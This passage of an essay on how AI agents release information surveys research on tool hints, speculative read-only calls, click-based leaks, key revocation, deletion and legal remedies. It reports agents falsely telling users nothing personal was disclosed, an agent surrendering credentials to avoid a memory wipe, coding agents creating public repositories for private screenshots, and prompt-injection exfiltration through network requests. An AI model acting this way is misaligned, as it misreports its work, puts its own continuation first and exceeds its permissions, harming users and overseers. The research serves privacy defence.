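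The open-world hint comes closest to indicating whether an action has observers, but it covers both incoming and outgoing information. The blog presents it largely as a warning about what may come in, such as a web page with malicious instructions. It gives less attention to what goes out, although it suggests that a client could detect when a session combines tools that read private data with tools that communicate externally. It also stresses that the risk of a tool, such as one that searches a user's emails, depends on which other tools the agent has.

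Clients most often use the hints today to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A client might skip confirmation for a read-only tool on a trusted server. About 17 percent of users go further and turn on GitHub's read-only mode. Such a mode prevents changes to state, but a read-only web search would still send its query.

A server can also give false hints. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for developers, tells clients never to base decisions about tools on hints from untrusted servers. To guarantee that data cannot leave, the blog recommends network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment for running the agent.

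### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers, drafting and checking the labels with AI assistance. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. R4 covers about a fifth of the tools, and more than half of the 203 labelled as having any effect. R4 includes destruction as well as disclosure, so these figures don't show how many tools inform outsiders.

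They then translated the protocol's hints into their classes. A read-only tool becomes R0. Any other open-world tool becomes R4, and a closed-world tool becomes R3 if it is destructive and R1 if it is not. Because the read-only hint is checked first, a web search correctly labelled as read-only and open-world gets R0, and the open-world hint has no effect.

The two labels could be compared for 481 tools, and they differed for 118. The hints gave the higher class for 85 of those tools and the lower class for 33. Some disagreement was unavoidable because no combination of hints translates to R2. Part of the rest is probably due to the rule that treats missing hints as the worst case, which puts a tool without hints in R4.

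The lower ratings are more worrying. Fourteen tools that the registry labels R4 had hints that translated to R0 or R1. A client that relied on the hints and asked for approval only at R2 or above would have let an agent use these tools without asking. It would also have asked for approval for 41 tools for which the registry requires none.

The reliability of these comparisons depends on the registry's labels, which are still drafts. As a check, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. The review was not independent, because Sufi is a coauthor of the study and made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches.

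The match rate of 51 percent also understates agreement across the whole registry, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, and those were the hardest to agree on. Sufi confirmed 28 of the 34 sampled R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. He moved 15 of the other R1 tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise the match rate to about 74 percent.

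Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about outside observers, who can carry out the recovery, and whether to count possible failures. The ratings are therefore good evidence that "restorable" needs a tighter definition, but they don't show how many of the 536 labels are right, because nobody has compared the labels with an independent standard. The registry also counts each tool once, regardless of how often agents call it.

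### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts calls instead of tools. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API and had its own model, Claude, classify each one. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, and Anthropic's example is an email to a customer.

That is roughly 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample, or a little under one per hundred calls, but the rate probably varies widely between agents. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files dozens of times in one task. Anthropic notes that sampling by call gives such agents extra weight. An agent that answers customers by email could take an irreversible action in every task and barely affect the average.

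The figure has other weaknesses. Claude had each call and its context but could not distinguish real calls from tests, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls were tests. For privacy reasons, its researchers could not check the underlying data by hand. The sample covers a single provider from late 2025 to early 2026, and agents have become more widely used since.

The 0.8 percent also doesn't measure information release, because Claude was judging whether an action could be reversed. A web search would count as harmless under Zhai and colleagues' approach, but might not under Waghmare and Sufi's if the agent had just read a customer's file. The share of calls from which an outsider learns something could be much higher than 0.8 percent.

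### When a tool promises that an act can be undone

Descriptions of reversibility can also change what agents do. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested agents on requests that fitted two records equally well. A user might ask the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two passengers have that name, and the agent should ask which passenger the user means. In the standard version, the cancellation tool's description warns that the action is permanent. In a second version, given to 13 agents, the description says that a restore tool can undo the action at any time.

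Agents that had held back under the warning acted more often when promised that the action was reversible. In one variant, the user first asked to cancel another passenger's reservation, which was easy to identify, and then Silva's. Four agents cancelled one of the ambiguous reservations 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the tool was reversible. In another variant, the search tool's description warned that it returned only the first match, and three agents' cancellation rates rose by 29 to 38 points.

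Acting more readily is reasonable if the agent also tells the user about its doubt, so that she can object in time. Zhao and colleagues accept this as one way to justify acting. The agents mostly did not tell the user. In the variant where the search showed one reservation but reported that two existed, 12 agents acted at least once, and 11 of them mentioned another match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The newest Claude and GPT models were not tested on this variant. In the standard version, they looked up the second reservation whenever the search reported one, and never cancelled either reservation.

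In another variant, which is closer to information release, the user asks the agent to email the details of Silva's reservation to a third party, and the search lists both passengers. If the agent guesses wrong, it sends a stranger's travel plans to someone who should not have them. Of 36 agents, 31 went ahead more often with this request than with the cancellation, and five sent the details in at least 90 percent of runs. Qwen3 Coder Next, for example, cancelled in 18 percent of runs and sent the details in 98 percent.

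The agents may not have thought of sending as having consequences. The tools' wording may also explain this, because the cancellation tool warned that its action was permanent and the sending tool had no warning. Either way, the agents took less care with sending, which no restore tool could reverse. A calendar tool that truthfully described a cancelled meeting as restorable might likewise make an agent quicker to cancel, and so to notify the supplier, but Zhao and colleagues did not test a tool that both changes state and informs others.

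## How searches and other read-only calls disclose information

A web search leaves the company's stored data unchanged but gives the search provider a copy of the query. An agent also discloses information when it fetches a web page, looks up a customer in a database that another firm hosts, or asks an online service for today's loan rates.

According to Mohammadi and colleagues, a read-only call can disclose information to an observer through three channels. The *arguments* are the content of the request, such as the words of a query. The *destination* is the server or collection that receives it. A request to an oncology collection reveals what topic the agent has inferred for its task, even if the query is blank. The *metadata* includes the request's size and timing, its place in the sequence of calls, and the number of retries.

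Agents usually write the arguments for these calls themselves, so users may not know what was sent. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more queries for outside search providers. In one example, when a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8, ChatGPT might first search for recent CCR8 drug development and then for "CHS-114 conference 2025", a more specific query that the researcher never typed. ChatGPT may also draw on saved memories. If a user has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for vegan restaurants in that city. OpenAI does not give the providers the user's IP address or account details, which makes queries harder to link to a person, but the content of a query can still identify someone.

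### Calls made on a guess

In the lease example, the agent used a search on tenants' rights and abandoned an apartment search and a request for loan rates. Mohammadi and colleagues call the ordered log of everything sent the *issued trace*, *S*, and the part the agent ends up using the *committed trace*, *C*. Here *S* contains all three calls and *C* contains only the tenants' rights search.

For an observer *i*, O*ᵢ*(*S*) is what *i* can record of the issued trace, and O*ᵢ*(*C*) is what *i* would have recorded if the software had sent only the committed calls. The *marginal exposure* is whatever appears in the first and not in the second:

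Δ*ᵢ* = O*ᵢ*(*S*) \ O*ᵢ*(*C*)

For the search provider, this is the apartment search, and for the loan service, it is the loan request.

O*ᵢ*(*C*) describes a run that never took place. Deleting the abandoned calls from the log does not exactly reproduce it, because those calls also fill caches, use up rate limits and shift the timing of other requests. Even a speculative call that turns out to be useful can add to the exposure if the observer records times, because it arrives earlier than it otherwise would have.

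Some designs allow guessing only with read-only tools, since an abandoned read leaves no change to undo. Mohammadi and colleagues state in Proposition 2, "Read-only is not observation-free", that this limit does not preserve privacy, because a read-only call can inform an observer through any of the three channels. The lease example shows this, because both abandoned calls only read. No later step can erase what the observer recorded (their Proposition 1), so any protection has to act before the call is sent.

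### Testing what a provider could infer

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on 30 tasks, each with a hidden sensitive topic in a field such as health, employment or finance. They fixed in advance the calls the agent would end up using, so that any difference would come from the guessed calls. Claude Opus 4.7 played the adversary, which saw what a provider would see and picked the topic from a list of 30. A random pick would be correct with probability 0.033.

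They then ran a larger test with 150 tasks and 150 possible topics. This time, a language model made the guesses. The researchers replayed the same guesses under every policy, three times per task, for 450 paired trials. The table shows how often the adversary picked the right topic.

| How the software handles guessed calls | 30 tasks, fixed plan | 150 tasks, replayed guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no guesses | 0.44 | 0.080 |
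| Sends every guess unchanged | 0.97 | 0.104 |
| Cleans up the record afterwards | 0.97 | 0.104 |
| Allows only read-only tools | 0.97 | 0.124 |
| Allows only tools on an approved list | 0.97 | 0.104 |
| Rewrites sensitive arguments before sending | 0.53 | 0.029 |
| Uses a local substitute | 0.42 | 0.000 |
| *Chance* | *0.033* | *0.0067* |

Rewriting replaces a query such as "tenant rights lease termination penalty" with a generic one before it goes out. A local substitute answers the guessed call from a source the company trusts, so the outside provider receives nothing. Only these two policies in the table clearly reduced what guessing revealed. The read-only rule had little to exclude, because all five tools in the experiments were search or lookup tools.

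Local substitution reached zero because the prototype kept the substitute's answer even when the agent turned out to need the call. In a separate run of the 150 tasks, the prototype sent the provider no calls under this policy. In the fixed-plan test, the needed call still went out, and the adversary did about as well as when there was no guessing. Substitution can therefore remove the disclosure that guessing adds, but it reaches zero only if the company can do without the provider.

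The fixed-plan test also probably overstates how much guessing adds. In the replay, the adversary's success rose only from 0.080 without guessing to 0.104 with it, which could be due to chance. When a language model planned the original 30 tasks, the adversary's success rose from 0.34 to 0.49. The adversary did far better than chance even without guessing, so a large part of the disclosure came from searches the agent needed.

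These protections did not visibly hurt the agent's work. Another Claude model graded the final answers on 30 tasks, and success scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.83 across the 12 policies the researchers compared. Rewriting and substitution both scored 0.79, and making no guesses scored 0.83, but the test was too small to separate them. Guessing saved only 5.4 percent of the median task's time with one search tool, and 12.3 percent when the software sent at least three guesses in parallel. Given these figures, I would turn guessing off for sensitive work.

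Most of the information was in the calls' arguments. In a small test on nine tasks, the adversary identified all nine topics from arguments and tool names, five from destinations and tool names, and three from tool names alone. Filtering personal details out of free text before sending it made no measurable difference; a search about eviction law, for example, reveals its subject without naming anybody.

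The result also held with a real search provider. When the researchers sent the queries for the 30 tasks to DuckDuckGo, the adversary identified the topic in 49% of the unprotected traces and 4% of the rewritten ones.

### Labels and side exits

Rewriting works only if the software can identify the sensitive arguments. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that their checks keep forbidden information out of the marginal exposure if every label is correct, every rewrite removes what it should, and every call passes through the check before anything else receives it.

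Their own labeller falls well short of the first condition. The researchers compared its labels with those from Claude Opus 4.7 on 394 calls, using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. It scored 0.59 for destinations, 0.45 for types of effect and only 0.10 for arguments, because it marked every argument "intent-revealing" whatever its content. This may partly explain the good results for rewriting, since a more selective labeller would leave more queries intact but would sometimes miss a sensitive one. When the researchers deliberately marked about a fifth of the sensitive labels as public, the adversary's success rate against rewriting doubled from 0.029 to 0.058, which was still only half the unprotected rate in that test.

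Complete mediation, the requirement that every call pass through the check, is easy to break by accident. A retry queue, a cache or an error-reporting service may receive the original query before the check rewrites it. In one test, an adversary who saw only the agent software's own log, with each argument cut to 20 characters, did nearly as well as one with the provider's full view (0.24 against 0.26). Such a log may be harmless on the company's own disk, but many companies send their logs to an outside monitoring firm.

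### Queries that reveal more together

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an adversary can work out private facts, which is harder than choosing a topic from a list. Most of its 1,001 research tasks require an agent to move between a company's private documents and the web. The adversary, also a language model, sees only the agent's web queries, in order.

In one example, the agent makes two searches about how much online traffic to a shop called Lee's Market grew in 2020. It finds the answer, 15 percent, in a private document. Its next question happens to require a public statistic with the same value, so it searches for that figure. An observer who reads all three queries can conclude that the shop's online traffic grew by 15 percent, although no single query states it. This is known as the mosaic effect.

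Gurung and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways. In one, they rewarded it only for doing the research well. In the other, they also penalised it for queries that gave away private facts. "Leakage" in the table is the share of tasks in which the adversary recovered at least part of a private fact.

| Version of the model | Tasks solved | Leakage | Web queries per task |
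|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained for the task alone | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained for the task and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training for the task alone improved the agent's research but also made it leak more private information, partly because it searched more. The model with privacy training also searched more than the original, but it named the company in 16.8 percent of its queries instead of 42.9 percent. Stripping every named entity from its queries as well reduced leakage to 1.1 percent, but the model then solved fewer tasks (52.6 percent). A written instruction to be careful reduced the original model's leakage only to 25.5 percent, and the main change was that the agent searched the web less.

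These rates come from documents about three invented companies and an adversary that sees one task's queries in isolation, which Gurung and colleagues describe as a stress test. The rates also depend on how capable the adversary is. When Claude Opus 4.7 played the adversary on 100 of the tasks, it found leakage in 52.0 percent for the original model, 75.7 percent after task training and 14.3 percent after privacy training. A provider that keeps old queries could later learn more from them by using a better model.

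### What encryption leaves visible

In Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments, an adversary who saw only the details that encryption leaves visible to a network operator, such as destination, timing and size, did little better than chance at identifying the topic (4% against 3.3%). But the test tools' server names did not reveal a topic, unlike the names of many real websites.

Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) found in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* that research agents contact 70 to 140 domains in a short time, which makes their traffic easy to identify. Using only the addresses and timings of these visits, an adversary recovered over 73 percent of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts, by the researchers' own measure of similarity. Over several sessions, the adversary also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. Defences such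 as adding decoy prompts or visiting a narrower range of sites reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29 percent on average. The study assumes the user has no VPN or similar service to conceal the destinations.

The timing, volume and sequence of messages can reveal what an agent is doing even when their destinations don't. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) examines the traffic that agents exchange with each other. An observer who could not read the messages identified which of nine kinds of task was under way 67% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The opening of the exchange alone was enough to identify the task 37% of the time, and that figure reached 67% when the exchange was 40% complete. An observer may therefore know what kind of task it was before anyone decides to roll it back.

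### Choices that give away a secret

Agents that use websites also disclose information through what they click. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants glucose test strips and has also mentioned a divorce. An agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a product category for divorced people. In 1,080 runs on Amazon and eBay, agents disclosed irrelevant facts about five times as often through clicks, scrolling and navigation as through typed text. Removing those facts from the request beforehand raised task success by up to 17.9 percent. The disclosure counts depend on a language model's judgement of which actions allowed an inference.

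*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. An agent learns a private fact on one website, then does a task on another that offers several options. Some options match particular values of the fact, and at least one general option completes the task without revealing anything. The user has told the agent not to give any website personal details. In one scenario, the agent reads that the user belongs to a trade union and later registers the user for a community event, either through the union or without an organisation.

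Across 7,630 sessions, agents chose the option that matched the secret 61.1 percent of the time. When they held a different secret, they chose a given option only 1.2 percent of the time, so a general preference for certain options cannot explain the result. Many of the choices were read-only. An agent that opened the help guide for the Premium plan changed no setting, but the website's log now showed which plan the user had.

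In 18.1 percent of sessions, the agent noted beforehand that it would not share the secret, but still revealed it in 56.7 percent of those sessions. In 34.5 percent of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final reply told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. A user who believes this has no reason to look for a leak or respond to one.

The agents rarely revealed the user's bank or health provider, but often revealed the user's occupation or subscription. They also leaked a fact more often when the earlier task had required them to use it. The websites were simple pages that the researchers had built, and the agents kept their full history in context, so rates may differ in other settings.

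Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*. They checked whether private items that an agent was using appeared in its tool-call arguments. With ordinary prompts, this happened in at most 2.7 percent of trials for each of five models, and never for three of them. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can keep a private record out of its requests and still reveal it through its choice of which link to click.

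### Treating a web read as a possible release

The address of a web page can carry private data too. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that fetching a page sends its full address to the website, and that websites commonly log it. A list of trusted sites is only a partial answer, since a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere. OpenAI's software instead checks whether a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact address. If it has, the agent may load the page automatically; otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user first.

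OpenAI applies the same mechanism to searches in Deep Research, its research agent. If a request would pass on something from the conversation, the software either blocks the request or shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation. Checking addresses stops an agent from putting a private fact into a new address, but it would not stop the agent from opening a public guide to the Premium plan, whose address the crawler may well have found.

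Checking only the agent's final answer would miss most leaks of this kind. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with malicious web pages in which 95 percent of successful attacks leaked data only through network requests, while the answer the user saw looked harmless. None of 120 control runs with harmless pages leaked anything. The experiment used one small model under conditions that favoured the attacker, so it is poor evidence of how often such attacks succeed elsewhere.

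Waghmare and Sufi tested whether an approval system should treat web reads as possible disclosures. They took 2,158 recorded runs of agents on two public benchmarks and determined where different rules would have required approval. One rule required it before any call that writes. The other, their session-aware guard, also required it before any web fetch made after the agent had read data, with no website exempt.

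An attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could tie the success to a particular call in 29 of them. The guard would have asked for approval of that call in all 29 runs, and the read/write rule would have done so in 18. When they reclassified web fetches as ordinary reads, the guard also would have asked for approval in only 18.

Over 1,209 runs without an attack, the extra coverage would have added only nine requests, with 1,904 from the guard and 1,895 from the read/write rule. Both average about 1.6 requests per run, which is a lot if a person has to answer them.

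The 29 out of 29 result doesn't measure how many attacks the guard would have prevented, because nobody paused the agents during the runs. The replay can't show whether a user would have refused the call or what the agent would have tried next. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the comparison leaves out the 18 successful attacks that Waghmare and Sufi could not tie to a call. The guard may also interrupt other kinds of work more often. Counting web fetches as possible disclosures added only 13 requests across the 1,209 runs, which suggests that these agents seldom went to the web after reading data. A research agent that moved back and forth between private files and the web, like those in Gurung and colleagues' tasks, would trigger the guard at almost every step.

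## Leaked data: copies, deletion and replaceable secrets

An ordinary page request can publish a secret if the site's traffic statistics are public, as Vanderbilt University's are. In 2026 a researcher linked AI agents to tens of thousands of requests for a single news page on the university's site. According to Fortune (2026), the statistics included one user's access key and the agents' queries about FBI crime data.

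A leaked item rarely stays where it first arrives. When the agent in the outage example posts its log summary with the API key, the chat service delivers the post to the contractors' devices and may also copy it into a search index, a backup and notification emails. Suppose a contractor pastes the summary into a ticket at her own firm, and someone who reads the ticket uses the key to download copies of customer records. The company can delete its post, and the chat service can clear its index, but neither can delete the ticket or find out who wrote down the key.

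### What deletion reaches

GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* shows how much work it takes to delete one item from a shared project. A GitHub repository stores a project's code along with earlier versions of its files, so a password deleted from the current version stays in the history. To remove it there too, the owner has to rewrite the history on their own machine and overwrite the copy on the server.

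Even then, the password may survive in clones (complete copies on other people's computers), forks (copies under other accounts), cached pages and pull requests (proposed changes that others can review). An administrator can clear the cached pages and pull requests, but the owner has to ask each holder of a clone or fork to clean up or delete it. If one colleague forgets and later sends work from an old clone to the server, the password returns with it.

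The cleanup can also point people to the secret. Rewriting the history changes the identifier of every version from the affected one onwards. GitHub warns that someone with an old clone can notice the mismatch and use it to find what the owner removed. The deletion then releases new information to that person, because it shows which part of the project was sensitive.

*How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) tracked secrets that developers had exposed on GitHub in the spring of 2018. About 6 percent were gone within an hour and 19 percent after 16 days. The study found no case in which an owner who removed a secret but kept the repository had also rewritten its history, so anyone could still read those secrets in earlier versions.

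GitHub tells owners to start by revoking a leaked password or key, and adds that this may be enough to solve the problem.

### How soon strangers try an exposed key

An owner who notices a leak at once may still be too late. Meli and colleagues uploaded a known string to GitHub once a minute for a day, and their own search found it in a median of 20 seconds. For the *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report*, Kaduri and Braun (2023) planted keys as bait, and an outsider used one of the GitHub keys after two minutes.

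How soon someone tries a leaked key depends heavily on where it leaked. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* lists the fastest attempts in an experiment by Cybenari: under 60 seconds on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, 127 seconds on GitHub, 50 minutes on the text-sharing site Pastebin, 47 hours on a web server and 6.9 days on DockerHub, which distributes packaged software. Because these are the fastest times, they are a poor guide to how soon a typical key is tried. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* gives an average of 17 minutes before someone first probed a working Amazon cloud key.

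Both companies and attackers try keys leaked on GitHub. When a researcher for the SANS Internet Storm Center posted Amazon keys there as a trap, the first alerts came within minutes, and almost all the attempts to use them came from one company. According to The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 4.6.24* (2024), GitHub also scans for anything that looks like an Amazon key and sends it to Amazon, which checks it and emails the owner almost immediately. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an attacker who was collecting exposed Amazon keys from GitHub and using them to mine cryptocurrency.

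All of these experiments used places that strangers can search. In a chat channel with a dozen contractors, the key might go untried for weeks, or forever.

### Revoking the API key

A leaked key is the best counterexample to the claim that information release is irreversible. After the company revokes the key, the contractors still remember it, but the service no longer accepts it.

How much this achieves depends on what happened first. In the invented timeline below, the key gives access to a customer database.

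| Time | Event | Does the old key work? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent posts the log summary, including the key | Yes |
| 10:12 | An outsider uses the key to download 4,000 customer records | Yes |
| 10:20 | An engineer restores the checkpoint from before the agent's first call | Yes |
| 10:25 | The engineer deletes the post | Yes, for anyone who copied it |
| 10:40 | The company revokes the key and issues a new one | No |
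| 11:00 | The outsider tries to download more records | No |

Rotating the key (replacing it and revoking the old one) at 10:10 would have prevented the whole loss. Rotating it at 10:40 protects the records from then on, but is too late for the 4,000 that the outsider has already copied. A database backup doesn't help either, because the download changed nothing in the database.

The outsider may also have used those 28 minutes to create another way in, such as a second account, which can keep working after the company revokes the key. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, looked at what 119 leaked GitHub keys allowed. Together, the keys gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. Thirteen could administer an entire organisation, and 20 could change the automated steps that build and release software. So after revoking a key, the owner also has to find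 out what others did with it. One owner in the study, who develops firmware for radio transmitters used in drones and toys, first told the researchers that the key could only read public code, but it had full access. The developer revoked it and found no sign of tampering in the project's history.

Deleting or replacing a leaked secret doesn't start until someone notices the leak. Demir and colleagues searched about ten million websites as they stood in September 2025 and found 1,748 working keys, which had been public for 12 months on average. They emailed the owners and then checked daily whether each key was still on the website and whether it still worked. Within two weeks, the number of keys on the websites had fallen by half, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26 percent.

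Many owners had thus deleted the key without revoking it. Demir and colleagues consider this a partial fix because cached and archived copies of the page remain. They suggest that some owners thought deletion was enough, while others used the same key for several purposes and would have had to replace it everywhere. After almost six months, 56 percent of the keys they had been able to check at the start still worked. Some keys had also reappeared on the websites, probably by accident.

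Other data also suggest that revocation is slow. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by the security company GitGuardian, reports that in a set of leaked secrets the company confirmed as working in 2022, more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such leaks, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but its figure is consistent with what Demir and colleagues found.

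Deletion is still useful when revocation is uncertain. GitGuardian's *How to remediate sensitive data leaks* gives the example of a password that people have reused in many places and can't be sure they have changed everywhere.

The objection therefore holds for the key but not for the data it protects. If the company revokes the key before anyone uses it, its release does no lasting harm, and calling that release irreversible is true but unhelpful. Revoking the key doesn't help with the rest of the log summary, which might include customers' names, because the company can't issue new names.

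### Secrets that nobody can replace

A secret is replaceable if its owner can change the fact it describes. An API key is replaceable because the company can change which string the service accepts. The company can also change its plans, but doing so has drawbacks. If a supplier learns from a leaked email that the company would pay up to $50 a unit, the company can look for another supplier, though it may have to wait longer or pay more. Some plans stop being secret anyway, such as when the company launches an unannounced product.

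Nobody can replace a leaked diagnosis or private conversation with a new one, because these are facts about a person or about the past. A clinic can give a patient a new record number, which makes old documents harder to link to her, but anyone who has already connected her name with the diagnosis will still know it is hers.

Everything that an AI agent reportedly leaked in an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry was replaceable. Fry and her collaborators built an agent called Cass and gave it real accounts and a payment card. They told it not to share anything sensitive with a software engineer called George, who was Fry on another phone. George claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and could be restored only if Cass disclosed everything. According to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026), Cass handed over its API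 keys, usernames and passwords, then posted them on a public website. The team could change them all, but had to do so before a stranger read the page.

A much larger leak in 2026 exposed more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations, which the security company Glow found in public GitHub repositories. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that developers had asked coding agents to change a program and show what it looked like before and after. GitHub's command-line tool could add text to a pull request but could not attach a picture, so the agents created new public repositories, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them from the private pull requests. When Glow reproduced this in a lab, the agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that the images had to be hosted elsewhere, "so I created a new public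 repo".

The screenshots described in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) included an internal payments console, unreleased features and customers' billing records. The company can redesign the console, and the features will eventually be public, but it can't change what its customers have already paid.

A company would have had trouble even finding these images. Heaton reports that 93 percent of the cases were in repositories under an employee's personal username, which a check of the company's own account would miss. Tools that scan for leaked passwords read text, not pictures. Rejecting the agent's code change would not have removed the images, because they were in a separate public repository.

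The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports 53 instances. The images came from users who had not opted out of having their data used for training, and the agents sent them from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems. The links were unlisted, so viewing an image required knowing its address. OpenAI worked with the hosting companies to remove most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest.

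Deletion may have worked better here than on GitHub. If nobody opened an unlisted image before the hosting company removed it, the image may have revealed nothing to anyone outside that company. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026), OpenAI had already put the images through a filter meant to break the link with their owners. Such a filter can remove a name from a file, but it may not protect someone whose face is in the picture. OpenAI did not say what the images showed, and it was unclear whether the 53 cases meant 53 images or 53 users.

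### Copies in agent memory and training data

The observer may be another AI agent, which can turn one leaked item into several. Suppose a contractor's agent reads the chat channel and saves the log summary to its memory. Its software splits the text into pieces and indexes them. Later, the agent quotes the summary in a report on recent outages. It also writes itself a rule for handling the next outage and includes the API key in it. The index, the report and the rule may all remain after the contractor deletes the memory entry.

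In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) survey research on agents that store and reuse what they learn, and describe chains like this one. They note that recovery is harder to prove than an attack, because one successful example shows that a leaked item can influence an agent, while showing that the agent is free of it requires checking every place from which it could come back into use. Most of the work in the 683 papers they assembled deals with what agents let in, what they retrieve and how to contain a problem locally. They found little evidence on repairing the material that an agent has derived from a bad item, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

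If the contractor cooperates and has a checkpoint from before the post, restoring the agent's memory, index and files together would remove all of these copies.

Data is harder to delete once a model has trained on it. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights, and no single weight holds a particular diagnosis or email. Deleting a document from the training set affects only future models. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the document's influence from an existing model. Retraining the model without the document does this exactly, but for a large model it costs far too much to repeat for each request. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights to make the model behave as if it had never seen the document.

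It is hard to check that unlearning methods have worked. A developer can show that a model no longer repeats a diagnosis in reply to a set of test questions, but a differently worded question or a little more training may bring it back. For large language models, the methods that need less computation offer no general guarantee against this. Changing the developer's copy also doesn't affect copies of the weights that other people have downloaded, or answers the model has already given. Unlearning matters most for secrets that nobody can replace, because a revoked API key in a model's weights is harmless.

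### What courts can order

Courts can't make people forget what they have read, so the law mostly restricts what they may do with the information. In the United States, a trade secret is information that has value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Once it is generally known, it is no longer a trade secret, even if the owner later takes down the page that revealed it. But in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court accepted that information posted online can remain secret if the posting was obscure or brief enough that the relevant people did not learn of it.

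The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also covers people who learn a secret through someone else's mistake. A supplier who receives a secret formula in a misdirected email cannot legally use it if she knew or had reason to know, before she materially changed her position, that it was a trade secret and had reached her by accident. A prompt warning therefore gives the company legal protection, but a warning that arrives after she has built a production line around the formula might not bind her.

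Courts have a more developed procedure, which lawyers call a clawback, for privileged documents such as confidential advice from a lawyer to a client. In a large lawsuit, each side may hand over thousands of documents and sometimes includes a privileged one by mistake. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the sender can notify the other side, which must then return, set aside or destroy the document and any copies. The other side must also try to retrieve copies it has passed on, and it may not use the document until the judge has ruled on the claim of privilege.

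A clawback can keep the document out of evidence, but the opposing lawyer who read it may still know which witness the client is worried about. It is hard to prove that this knowledge influenced her questions. The procedure also depends on a judge with authority over the recipient, so it would not help against an anonymous reader who copied the document from a public repository.

The sender can also lose the privilege by being careless. Under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an inadvertent disclosure in a federal case does not waive privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and acted promptly to correct it. The parties can avoid arguing over those steps if the judge orders in advance that disclosures in the case will not waive privilege. Without such an order, a law firm whose AI agent sent the wrong memo to the other side would have to show what it had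 done to prevent the mistake.

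## What a correction restores after someone has read or acted

How much a correction can restore depends mostly on whether anyone has read the message, believed it or acted on it, and whether other people have then acted on what that reader did. The law firm whose agent sent the wrong memo would be in a much better position if nobody on the other side had opened it yet.

### Recalling an email inside one company

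Microsoft's Exchange Online, which many companies use for email, lets a sender recall a message. *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (Microsoft, 2023) explains that when a sender recalls an email in Outlook, Outlook sends a recall message to every recipient. Software in Microsoft's cloud intercepts the recall message, finds the original email in each recipient's mailbox and permanently deletes it. The email disappears from the recipient's phone or laptop the next time the device synchronises with the mailbox. If a mailbox is temporarily unavailable, the software keeps trying for up to 24 hours.

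An older version of Microsoft's email recall ran on the recipient's own computer. It worked only if the recipient had Outlook for Windows open, and only on unread emails in their main inbox. Microsoft said this version succeeded 40 to 50 percent of the time and the new one over 90 percent. It later told customers that people try to recall millions of emails each day and that 98 percent of those attempts succeed.

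"Success" here means that the software deleted the email, whether or not anyone had read it. The new version deletes read emails as well as unread ones, which is one reason its success rate is higher. The 98 percent would be the same if every recipient had read the email first, so it measures how well recall restores mailboxes, not how many people learned the contents.

Some copies also survive a successful recall. The software doesn't delete emails that a recipient has forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule. If a mailbox is under a legal hold, the recalled email still turns up when lawyers search it.

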